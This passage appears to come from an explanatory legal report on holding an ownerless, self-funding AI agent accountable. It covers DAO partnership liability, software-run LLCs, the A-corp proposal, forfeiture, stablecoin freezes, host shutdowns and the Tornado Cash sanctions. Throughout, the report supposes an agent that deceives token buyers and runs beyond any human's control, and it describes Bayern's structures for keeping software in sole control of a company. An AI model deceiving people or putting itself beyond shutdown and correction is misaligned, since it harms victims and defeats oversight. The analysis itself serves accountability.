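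| Holder | Likely to be a partner? | Could they change the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| **Has many votes and uses them** | Yes, under either theory | Yes, alone or with a few others |
| **Has few votes and uses them** | Yes under the bZx theory, doubtful under the Lido theory | Only with many others |
| **Has votes but never uses them** | Yes under the bZx theory; under the Lido theory, only if the holding is large enough to matter | Perhaps, if they started voting |
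| **Receives income but has no vote** | Unclear: California presumes so, but having no say in management counts heavily against it | No |
| **Only holds a tradable token** | No | No |

The agent loses $150 a day, but that would not prevent a partnership, since a business can aim to make a profit and fail. An agent run purely as an art project might not count as a business.

Partners could owe money to token buyers even without proof of fraud. Under the law Samuels used, the seller of an unregistered security can include anyone who, for their own financial benefit, urges people to buy it. Chhabria did not require Samuels to have seen Lido's posts. The sample agent constantly promotes its token, so the agent would fit this description well if a partnership ran it.

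It is harder to say whether the token is a security. SEC staff have said that typical memecoins are not. But Goodwin's *Digital Currency & Blockchain Quarterly Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Florida judge ruled partly in favour of people who had bought a memecoin called "Let's Go Brandon". The law firm warns that projects that are highly centralised or depend on a single promoter are most at risk.

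### How registration limits liability

Token holders can avoid becoming general partners by forming a recognised legal entity. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* lists Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming as states with laws that limit DAO members' liability. Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company since 2021. Members normally risk only what they put in, and the company must have a registered agent in the state to accept court papers.

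Since July 2024 Wyoming has also offered the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It needs at least 100 members who agree to adopt this form for a common nonprofit purpose. The association is legally separate from its members, so it can own property, sue and be sued, and members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It can make money but must use it for its nonprofit purpose. It can pay members reasonable sums for their work, including voting, but not dividends.

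The sample agent's 3,000 holders easily meet the minimum number, but they share no purpose beyond hoping the price rises. A token that paid out the agent's fees as profits would suit a limited liability company better. Neither form would protect members from the consequences of their own wrongdoing, such as writing the false claims, or cancel debts they already owed as partners.

A registered entity gives victims someone to sue but may leave them with less to collect. In a general partnership, they could pursue a wealthy investor's own money. With a registered entity, they can normally collect only from the entity, which may have no money they can recover if its funds are in the agent's enclave. Registration can therefore close the accountability gap without compensating anybody. It closes the incapacitation gap only if the entity can control the agent.

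Wyoming's 2021 law originally dissolved a DAO that approved no proposals and took no action for a year. Dissolution would end an abandoned DAO's legal existence but not switch off its agent, and victims would have a harder time finding someone to sue.

### Should people with little control have to pay?

Critics say that partnership liability punishes people who cannot control what a DAO does. After the Lido ruling, Miles Jennings, a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, told DL News that "even posting in a forum" could make members liable. His firm was a defendant, and DL News called such reactions overblown. The dismissal of Robot Ventures suggests that the ruling has limits. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* (2024), a more measured post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that buyers who became partners could face almost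 unlimited liability, which would discourage people from buying tokens. It recommends forming a proper legal entity.

A vote may also give token holders very little control. A lawsuit filed in New York in November 2025 alleges that the founders of Ocean Protocol, a decentralised AI project, falsely presented it as a DAO. According to the complaint, as Goodwin describes it, they converted about 660 million tokens reserved for the community and sold most of the proceeds, probably making more than $100 million. The defendants were expected to dispute the court's jurisdiction. If the allegations are true, it would be perverse to make ordinary token holders pay for what the founders did.

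The best reply is that the voters may be the only people who can change the agent once its launcher has gone, and liability gives them a reason to change it. Without liability, a founder could follow Kistner's plan and hand a business to a crowd so that regulators have nobody to pursue.

This reply is convincing only for people with enough votes to change the outcome. If ten holders have 60% of the votes and a majority can switch the agent off, it is reasonable to expect those ten to act when they learn that the agent is defrauding people. The other 2,990 cannot stop it even if they all agree. The Lido theory therefore seems fairer than the bZx theory, although courts still have to decide how large a holding is enough.

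Basing liability on voting could also discourage token holders from taking part in governance. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the 2022 settlement with bZeroX partly for this reason. Someone who voted against a harmful proposal could look more like a partner than someone who ignored it. If active voters left for fear of being sued, the agent might end up with nobody in charge. Courts or legislators could reduce this risk by protecting people who vote to restrict an agent or shut it down.

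Large holders could also sell their tokens when they expected trouble. They would still owe debts from their time as partners, but the power to stop the agent would pass to the buyers, who might be anonymous.

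## Can the agent or its assets be the defendant?

An AI agent cannot be a defendant because the law does not treat software as a legal person, but its money can be the defendant in some proceedings. Several scholars propose giving an agent a company or a limited legal status of its own, so that victims have something to sue even if whoever launched it has disappeared. Either approach could lead to a judgment, but the money would be much harder to collect if the only key to it is in an enclave.

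### Controlling money without owning it

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It need not be human: companies are legal persons, and so are some Hindu deities in India and, since 2017, a river in New Zealand, though each of these has people who act for it. Legislators could make AI agents legal persons too. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for sophisticated robots, but by 2020 it had decided that AI systems should have no legal personality.

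If the token holders named the sample agent as the defendant, a court would almost certainly dismiss the claim. The agent also does not legally own the $1 million in its wallet, although it has the key. The money probably belongs to the launcher, or perhaps to the people the agent deceived.

In practice, software can do many things without legal status. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account. *Autonomous Organizations*, also by Bayern, notes that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording property deeds, so a robot might be able to register a house without anyone noticing.

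### A company with no members

Bayern's best-known proposal uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form of company. Its owners are called members, and a private operating agreement sets its internal rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever the software decides.
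3. The founder transfers the software's equipment, and any intellectual property in it, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC can then own property and make contracts, and no human has a say in what it does. The software does not need to be especially intelligent, although Bayern notes that it would have to be able to hire a lawyer, because otherwise anyone who sued the LLC could win by default.

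The main critic is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and a company governed only by software is far from what legislators had in mind.

Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's detailed rules, and New York's rules let an LLC exist for a time without members. Virginia lets people create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding any. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even a dissolved LLC can sue and be sued while someone winds up its affairs, which may take years.

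Bayern also suggests two ways around the problem. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. At most 980 members could then support a change, so the software would keep control of the LLC.

These workarounds are more convincing than the memberless company because each LLC has members on paper. Only one state would have to allow them, since states normally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed. But no court seems to have ruled on any of these structures, and a judge who disliked the result could still look for a way to prevent it.

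LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's technique works but considers it dangerous, because software-run companies would have their greatest advantage in crime. Nobody can imprison them, and they could hide behind a company's identity while trading. LoPucki adds that US states cannot tell who controls the companies they register. This is still a problem because companies formed in the United States are now exempt from a federal duty to report their owners.

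An LLC would make the sample agent easier for its victims to deal with, though. They could sue the LLC and deliver the papers to its registered representative, and the state could dissolve the LLC. But a launcher who wants to put an agent beyond anyone's reach has little reason to register an LLC. People who do set up a legal entity, as Truth Terminal's creator did, are likely to be people a court could already find.

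### The Algorithmic Corporation

Even if the law allowed people to sue an AI, they might not know which one to sue. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one approved the change.

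Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. Thin identity means connecting each AI action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity means picking out a lasting agent, with reasonably stable goals, from many copies that split, merge and disappear. They think the law needs thick identity because people cannot fully control their agents. The law will therefore sometimes have to influence an agent directly, they argue, and it cannot do that by penalizing the wrong AI.

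The proposed solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that humans would own and AIs would run. A public registry would record the owners and the A-corp's public key. An AI could act for the A-corp only by signing with the matching private key, or with a token that grants narrower powers. For example, the AI in charge might give one copy of itself a token to read network settings and another a token to spend up to $100. Any act with a valid signature would count as an act of the A-corp. The A-corp could not argue that a copy exceeded its authority, because the copy would not exist legally.

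This solves the thin problem fairly directly, because a victim can use the signature to identify the A-corp and the registry to find its owners. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, but a court could make them pay more if they had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud.

The solution to the thick problem relies on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and a court can take the A-corp's money. So the AI with the main key has a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others could waste the funds or get the A-corp sued. A-corps that share control carelessly should go broke. Those that survive should each behave like a single agent and respond to the threat of a fine, even if nobody knows how many copies they contain.

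This argument is weaker, because it assumes that agents look after their money and that careless ones fail. Lobstar Wilde gave away its whole stock of tokens by mistake, but the publicity left it richer than when it started.

A-corps would also do little about agents that stayed outside the system. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people to adopt them voluntarily, partly because some businesses would prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues propose eventually requiring agents that deal with the public to register, and businesses to check that they have. The sample agent would then struggle to buy computing power from law-abiding suppliers.

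### Personality only for lawsuits

Qu and colleagues discuss a more limited kind of legal personality, meant to give courts a stable target. Claimants could sue the agent, and courts could fine it or order it to stop doing something. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. None of this would give the agent human-like rights.

The bond may be the most useful part, because someone other than the agent would hold the money. If the sample agent had deposited $100,000 with a bonding company and its token holders proved losses of $900,000, they would recover about 11 cents on the dollar even if nobody could access the agent's wallet. However, a launcher who planned to disappear would be unlikely to arrange a bond.

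### A shield for the launcher?

Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could protect the people behind an agent from liability. Suppose a launcher expects an agent to cause $50,000 of harm and gives it $10,000 and a legal identity. If victims can sue only the agent, they will lose at least $40,000 that the launcher might otherwise have had to pay. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post, makes a related objection to a proposal that would give more capable AIs fuller personhood. The more independent an AI was, the better it would protect its developer from lawsuits, so developers would have a reason to release highly autonomous systems.

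This is a good objection to replacing the launcher as defendant, but not to adding a second defendant. Qu and colleagues would keep launchers liable alongside the agent. Under the A-corp proposal, a person who carelessly created a harmful AI could not escape liability by putting it in an A-corp.

An agent with no money left is harder to deal with. It might lose everything in a bad trade before the victims get to court, and a fine has little effect on an agent that is already broke. Compulsory insurance would help. An insurer would probably also want somebody to be able to switch the agent off, which would be a useful side effect.

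Hu and Rong object that legal status does not give anyone control over an agent. They accept that an A-corp would close the accountability gap by giving victims someone to hold responsible. But sanctioning its owners would not by itself stop an agent that runs on an open-weight model in an enclave, so the incapacitation gap would remain. They compare the owners to a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator, who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it.

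They are right about an agent that is already sealed and paying its own bills. The objection is weaker if the A-corp keeps its money in a bank, because the bank can obey a court order without the agent's key. Arbel and colleagues advise against building A-corps on blockchains. If suppliers had to check the registry, cancelling an A-corp's registration could also cut off its computing.

### US states that rule out AI personhood

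By contrast, the US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that prevent government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states with such laws or bills by late June 2026.

| State | Status by late June 2026 |
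|---|---|
| **Idaho** | Law enacted in 2022 |
| **North Dakota** | Law enacted in 2023 |
| **Utah** | Law enacted in 2024 |
| **Oklahoma** | Passed by the House, 94–2, in March 2026 |
| **Tennessee** | Listed as pending, after a 93–2 vote in favour |
| **Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington** | Listed as pending |

*AI Regulation Tracker* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports the Tennessee vote, but it is unclear whether that bill became law. The Ohio bill was still in its House committee in March, according to the Ohio General Assembly's record.

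These laws make little difference to the sample agent, which already has no legal personality. They may not prevent Bayern's technique either, because the legal person is the LLC, not the software that runs it. Ohio's bill, *H. B. No. 469*, would go further. BeInCrypto reports that it would stop an AI from holding property or serving as an officer, director or manager. This seems to rule out both software-run LLCs and A-corps in Ohio, though the state might still recognize one formed elsewhere.

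The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". The Regulatory Review calls bans on AI personhood premature while research on AI cognition continues. It also says that they close the question permanently, but legislators can repeal a statute. The proposals for A-corps and limited personality do not depend on whether an AI is conscious, just as company law does not depend on whether a company is. They are meant to give victims a defendant, and a blanket ban on personhood would rule that out too.

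### Suing the property

Courts can sometimes hear a case against a thing instead of a person, which is called an action *in rem*. The classic example is the arrest of a ship. If nobody pays for a ship's fuel, or the ship damages another in a collision, the claimant can ask a court to arrest the ship. An officer typically attaches the court papers to the ship, which then cannot leave unless someone posts security for the claim. If no owner appears, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the claimants.

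A ship can be liable even when its owner is not. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court allowed a claim against a ship for a collision caused by a pilot whom the law required the ship to carry. Legislators could likewise allow claims against an agent's wallet for harm the agent does, regardless of who launched it. Qu and colleagues similarly propose attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets.

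Victims of an agent have no such general claim today, because ship arrest applies only to maritime disputes. LCX, the company that served court papers by token, named the coins in the wallet as a defendant, but it was trying to recover its own stolen property.

Governments have a broader power called civil forfeiture, which lets them take property connected with a crime without convicting anyone. In the United States, prosecutors file a case against the property, notify anyone they know may have an interest in it, and publish a notice. If nobody comes forward to claim the property, the court can award it to the government by default. Otherwise, prosecutors must show that the property was more likely than not connected with a crime, and even then an innocent owner may be able to keep it.

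Cryptocurrency can be forfeited like other property. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property that sanctions law could block. Coins in a wallet are different because whoever has the key controls them.

### The 69,370 bitcoin

In 2012 and 2013, a hacker stole about 70,000 bitcoin from Silk Road, an online drug market. US tax investigators later traced most of the coins to one address, where they had sat since 2013. They also identified the hacker, whom the court papers call only "Individual X". On 3 November 2020, Individual X signed an agreement to give up the remaining 69,370 bitcoin, then worth about $1 billion, and the government took control of them the same day. Prosecutors then filed a forfeiture case with the bitcoin as the defendant.

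Other people tried to claim the coins. One company, Battle Born Investments, said it had bought the rights to them from the bankruptcy estate of a man it believed was connected to the theft. A federal judge rejected the claim in 2022 because the company had not shown a real legal interest in the coins. An appeals court agreed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

The government won without publicly naming the hacker, but it needed the hacker's cooperation to get the coins. Even if investigators found the sample agent's launcher, the launcher could not help in the same way.

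Forfeiture does not require a conviction, but prosecutors would also have to prove that there was a crime. If no human intended the agent's false statements, there may have been no criminal fraud and so no proceeds to forfeit. If prosecutors won, the token holders could ask the Justice Department for a share of the money.

### What happens to money nobody claims?

Unclaimed money usually still has an owner. If the sample agent's launcher has died, the money probably belongs to their estate. If the launcher deliberately gave it up, a court might treat it as abandoned, and in common-law countries the first person to take possession of abandoned property can often keep it. But nobody can take possession of these coins without the key. The token holders may have a better claim to whatever the agent got from them by deception.

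Governments also collect unclaimed property. US states generally require banks and exchanges to hand over accounts whose owners have been out of contact for several years, often three to five. The state then keeps the money until the owner asks for it. California changed its law in 2025 so that exchanges can hand over cryptocurrency without selling it first. In England, the property of a dissolved company normally passes to the Crown.

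The US rules depend on a company holding money for somebody else. They would apply if the agent's money were in an exchange account that its launcher had opened and forgotten. They do not fit a private wallet, because no company holds the money in it. The owner of the rented machine cannot hand over the money either.

### Can a court take the funds without the key?

A court can decide who owns the agent's cryptocurrency, but its judgment does not transfer the coins. In Germany, prosecutors confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoin from a man who had secretly installed mining software on other people's computers. By early 2021 he had served his sentence without giving them the password, and they still could not access coins worth about €50 million.

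Judges in some countries can jail a person who refuses to hand over a key, but that would achieve nothing in the sample agent's case because no human knows the key. The issuer can probably freeze the $600,000 in stablecoins and may be able to issue replacement coins to the victims, but the $400,000 in ether cannot move without the agent's signature.

The agent could choose to pay a judgment against it. It may be able to read a judgment sent to its social media account, and its model may have been trained to respect the law. A claimant would lose little by sending the judgment, but nobody could force the agent to comply.

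A judgment could also become useful later if the agent sent its ether to an exchange, because the claimants could ask a court to order the exchange to hand it over. Recovering the ether from a supplier that had accepted it in good faith as payment would be harder.

Switching off the rented machine could leave the victims worse off, because the key to the ether might be lost with it. Authorities might have to choose between stopping the agent's false claims now and waiting in case the ether reaches someone who must obey a court. While they wait, the agent would keep spending $150 a day more than it earns, or about $55,000 a year.

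## What can courts and authorities stop or freeze when there is no one to order?

Courts and authorities can take away some of an ownerless agent's money, and can often stop the agent itself, by giving orders to the companies it depends on, even if those companies have done nothing wrong. For the sample agent, the most important companies are the stablecoin's issuer and the owner of the rented machine. The issuer can freeze $600,000, which would mainly help the victims, and the machine's owner can switch the agent off, which would end its false claims.

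Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly the systems an agent depends on resist intervention or collapse. The sample agent's hardness is uneven, because its ether is very hard to reach but its model runs on a computer that somebody could easily unplug.

### Seven choke points

The times in the table are rough estimates, and they start once a judge or official has decided to act.

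| Choke point | Legal instrument | Speed | Effect on the sample agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stablecoin issuer** | Court order, seizure warrant or sanctions | Minutes to days | Freezes $600,000 |
| **Exchanges** | Freezing order, seizure warrant or sanctions | Hours to days | None, unless the agent sends money to one |
| **Model company** | Its own terms of service, or an injunction | Minutes, once it finds the account | None, because the agent runs its own copy |
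| **Computing host** | Injunction or search warrant | Hours, once somebody finds the machine | Stops the agent, but may lock up its ether for good |
| **Enclave maker** | No established instrument | Weeks at least | Outsiders may stop trusting the enclave, but the agent keeps running |
| **Web host, domain registrar and internet providers** | Injunction, blocking order or product-safety order | Days to weeks | Hides its website from most visitors |
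| **Social network** | Its own rules, a court order or a notice of illegal content | Hours to weeks | Probably ends most of its $50 a day |

Deciding to freeze assets usually takes longer than carrying out the freeze. LCX lost its money in January 2022 and did not obtain its freezing order until June.

Hu and Rong would have authorities turn to enclave makers, who have less power to intervene than their position suggests. A maker can revoke the certificate behind one processor's quotes, so that anyone who checks a quote sees that the maker no longer vouches for it. That might deter buyers, but it would not stop the program, because a running enclave does not need its maker's permission to continue.

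### Orders to people who did nothing wrong

A US federal injunction normally binds only the parties to a lawsuit, their associates, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in active concert or participation" with them. Victims of the sample agent could sue its unnamed launcher and send the resulting injunction to the owner of the machine it runs on. The owner might reply that there is nobody to act in concert with, because the launcher has gone and the agent is not a person. The victims could avoid this argument by also suing the owner and asking only for the shutdown, though they would still need a legal basis for suing an innocent owner.

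Federal courts can also require outsiders to help carry out an existing order. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court approved an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The company was closely connected to the matter, the help was not burdensome, and the FBI could not record the numbers without it. An order to the owner of the machine running the agent is likely to meet the same three conditions.

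Since 2001, EU copyright law has required member states to let copyright owners seek injunctions against intermediaries whose services other people use to infringe, even if the intermediary is innocent. In 2011, an English judge used the resulting British law to make the internet provider BT block a piracy website. English courts later extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods, relying only on their general power to grant injunctions. In 2018, the UK Supreme Court decided that the claimant should normally pay the provider's compliance costs. An English judge could use the same general power against a computing host, although no reported case seems to have involved an AI agent.

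Social networks are harder to compel in the United States. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court ruled that Yelp did not have to delete reviews that a lower court had found defamatory, because federal law protects websites from liability for what others post. X could still suspend the sample agent under its own rules. In the EU, anyone can notify a social network or hosting company of illegal content, and a company that ignores a well-founded notice can lose its protection from liability.

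In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal judges cannot freeze a defendant's assets just to keep money available for damages. The token holders would therefore have to argue that particular coins in the wallet are theirs because the agent got them by fraud. English judges can freeze any of a defendant's assets up to the value of the claim, and a bank or exchange that knowingly helps move frozen assets is in contempt of court.

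Criminal investigators have an easier route, because a search warrant targets a place or an object. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 1978 that police can search the premises of people they do not suspect. An officer could seize the rented machine without knowing who launched the agent, but would need good grounds to believe that someone had used it in a crime. As with forfeiture, that is hard to show if no human intended the agent's lies.

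### Stablecoin freezes under the GENIUS Act

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) allows an approved stablecoin issuer to issue coins only if it has the technical means to comply with any "lawful order", including an order to freeze coins, and does comply. Large issuers can already freeze coins.

The Act defines a lawful order as one that requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of coins it has issued. A court or federal agency must issue the order under federal law, and the order must specify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. The definition does not require the order to name the coins' owner, so an order that gave only the sample agent's wallet address would seem to be enough, despite the accountability gap.

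The duty is not yet in force. The Act takes effect 18 months after its enactment, or 120 days after the main regulators issue final rules if that is earlier (Paul, Weiss, *GENIUS Act Ushers in Comprehensive Federal Regulation of Payment Stablecoins*). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, finished its rule in October 2026, too late to bring the date forward. Both the rule and the Act take effect on 18 January 2027 (*OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework*, 2026). The OCC and the Treasury will write separate rules on sanctions and money laundering.

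US exchanges and similar businesses are not allowed to offer a stablecoin from a foreign issuer such as Tether unless the issuer is able and willing to comply with lawful orders. This gives the issuer a strong commercial reason to obey a US judge, even if it has no office in the country.

The words "under Federal law" could matter a good deal to the 3,000 token holders, because most fraud claims between private parties rest on state law. LCX's freezing order, for example, came from a state court. A state judge's order does not clearly count as a "lawful order", so the Act's main guarantee may not cover the token holders. An issuer would probably obey such an order anyway, and the Act separately requires it to be able to block transactions that violate state law.

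For victims, burning the agent's coins could be more useful than freezing them. If a court had the issuer destroy the agent's $600,000 in coins and issue replacements to victims with proven losses of $900,000, the victims would recover about 67 cents on the dollar without anyone needing the agent's key.

### What a freeze leaves behind

The agent loses only $150 a day, so the freeze would barely affect it for years. The table assumes that ether keeps its value and that suspending the agent's social media account ends its entire income of $50 a day.

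| Measure | Money it can spend | Daily loss | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $1,000,000 | $150 | 6,667 days, or about 18 years |
| **Suspend its account** | $1,000,000 | $200 | 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years |
| **Freeze the stablecoin** | $400,000 | $150 | 2,667 days, or just over 7 years |
| **Do both** | $400,000 | $200 | 2,000 days, or about 5½ years |
| **Switch off the machine** | None | None | It stops at once |

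The freeze might work better than these figures suggest, because some suppliers may not accept ether. But a court should not rely on that, because the agent needs only one hosting provider that accepts it.

Orders against the computing host therefore matter more. An investigator would first have to find the machine, perhaps from the rent payments or the agent's network traffic. The token holders or a prosecutor would then have to persuade a judge, who would hear only one side, to issue the order, and the machine's owner would have to switch it off. The owner cannot look inside the enclave to check that it is running the agent, so the order has to identify the machine precisely. If the agent has copies elsewhere, every host needs an order at the same time.

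The victims could still lose the ether in a shutdown, but freezing the stablecoin first would keep most of the money recoverable.

### Botnet takedowns

Police and companies have experience stopping software whose operators will not cooperate, such as botnets. A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software that takes commands from its operators' servers. The operators are often anonymous or abroad, so investigators target the servers and the software.

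In August 2023 the FBI and its foreign partners took down Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It obtained warrants under a federal rule that, since December 2016, has let a single judge authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts. The FBI then redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a program that removed the malware. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

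The authorities that took down Qakbot announced no arrests, and in December 2023 Microsoft spotted a new version of it in a small phishing campaign. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with leading the group behind Qakbot, alleging that he had switched to other methods of attack after the takedown.

In October 2020, Microsoft and a financial industry group sued the unnamed operators of TrickBot, a botnet that had infected more than a million devices since 2016. They accused the operators, in a federal court in Virginia, of computer intrusion and of infringing Microsoft's copyright and trademarks. The court let them have the botnet's servers disabled, cut off services to its operators, and block the operators from renting more servers.

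By Microsoft's count, the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 core servers TrickBot had when the operation began, and 58 of the 59 its operators then tried to add. In total, they disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, in under two weeks. But TrickBot was infecting computers again in the following months, and its operators did not retire it until early 2022.

The FBI's method would not work on the sample agent because the agent accepts no commands from outside its enclave, while Qakbot accepted them from whoever controlled its servers. Microsoft's method fits much better because it relies on hosting companies, and the ban on renting more servers would be especially useful against an agent with $400,000 to spend. Both botnets came back because people rebuilt them. An abandoned agent has nobody to rebuild it, so a single well-aimed shutdown should be more likely to last.

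### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Sanctions bind far more people than an injunction, since they forbid everyone under a country's jurisdiction to deal with the target. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. In *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), it accused the service of laundering more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The $7 billion may include a lot of lawful money, because Dutch investigators in the case against Tornado Cash's developer linked only $1.2 billion to thefts.

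By then nobody could change the program's core, because in 2020 its developers had held a ceremony, with more than 1,100 participants, that permanently removed their control over the contracts that pool users' money. The Treasury still listed 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which could not be changed, along with the website and a donation address. Three months later it replaced this listing with one covering 53 Ethereum addresses. Americans with money in the pools could apply for a licence to withdraw it.

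Companies reacted quickly. Circle froze the stablecoins in the listed contracts, and GitHub removed the project's code. The contracts kept running, but use of the service fell sharply. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that transaction volume fell by about 72%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found a fall of more than 90% within a month on each of the three blockchains it studied. On Ethereum, where users had made over 3,800 deposits a week, total activity settled in the low hundreds.

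The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the contracts, which matters because a mixer hides its users better when its pools hold more money. Brownworth and colleagues found that the value held rose above its earlier level in every Ethereum pool except the largest, so the service remained usable. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and then kept shrinking. This is doubtful, because subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their own transaction counts leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025. The evidence that use collapsed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the pools emptied.

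Brownworth and colleagues also studied the specialised businesses, called "builders", that choose which transactions go into most new blocks of Ethereum's ledger. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions, but some large builders began excluding them once a district court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included them. Because these blocks earned lower fees, the researchers attribute the refusal of those builders to cooperate to principle rather than profit. Cooperation was strongest among users and weakened with distance from the transaction, which is a good reason to direct orders at the companies closest to an agent.

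### *Van Loon* and the delisting

Six users of Tornado Cash, funded by the exchange Coinbase, sued to overturn the sanctions. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. TREA* on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can alter, remove or keep others from using.

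The Treasury argued that its rules define property to include contracts and services "of any nature". The appeal court answered that contracts and services are also things people can own, and that the programs were neither. It added that the sanctions did not stop the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The lower court had compared the programs to vending machines, but according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeal court replied that a vending machine has an owner.

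The sanctions stayed in place for months after the ruling, according to Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. DeFi Education Fund reports that the U.S. Department of the Treasury tried to limit the judgment to the unchangeable contracts, since the court had not decided whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" or whether its changeable contracts were property. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, and in its *Notice* (2025) it told the trial court that the case was moot. The judge disagreed, and in April he declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. *A Whirlwind of Change* (Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues, 2025) points out that other mixers and one of Tornado Cash's founders remained under sanctions.

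Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear revival in use by June 2025, which suggests that sanctions can do lasting damage even when a court later finds them unlawful.

*Van Loon* gives an AI agent little protection. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* argues that the ruling's reasoning would not cover a network over which a DAO keeps some control. The ruling is even less relevant to coins in a wallet or a rented computer, since people can own both. The sample agent's operator has vanished, but the agent still runs on a computer that somebody owns.

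Sanctions would be a poor fit for other reasons. The Treasury would have to show that a foreign person had an interest in the wallet, which is difficult when nobody knows who the launcher is. A misleading memecoin is also not the kind of national security threat the law describes. An agent that laundered money for North Korea would be a much more likely target.

### Changing the blockchain itself

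None of these measures would work on the $400,000 in ether unless it reaches a company that must obey a court. The people who run Ethereum could in theory move it by changing the ledger, and they have done something similar once.

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum that had raised about $150 million. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a separate contract. The fund's rules kept the money there for several weeks, which gave people time to debate a response. On 20 July most of the network's operators adopted new software that transferred the ether to a contract from which investors could get refunds. The transfer left earlier transactions in place and changed only who could withdraw the money, though people often call it a rollback. A minority rejected the change and kept using the old ledger, now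 called Ethereum Classic.

No court ordered this, and it would be hard to order, because the operators are spread across many countries and each chooses which software to run. They have also become less willing to make such changes. In 2017 an accident locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of Parity wallets. A proposal to release it failed the next year, so the operators are unlikely to change Ethereum over $400,000.

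Operators of smaller networks can act faster. In May 2025 the operators of Sui, a newer blockchain, refused to process transfers of about $160 million that a hacker had taken from the exchange Cetus, and then voted to recover the money. If an agent kept its funds on a similar network, the operators could also block them.

### Mistakes that harm bystanders

When a court issues an order without hearing the other side, it can harm people the order was not aimed at. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Nevada to give it control of more than 20 internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose free service some criminals used to direct malware. Microsoft meant to block only the malicious addresses, but a technical error cut off legitimate ones too. No-IP said millions of innocent users had lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the companies settled.

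People can violate sanctions without doing anything. The Fifth Circuit noted that anyone can send cryptocurrency to a stranger without the stranger's consent, so people could have violated the Tornado Cash sanctions just by receiving some.

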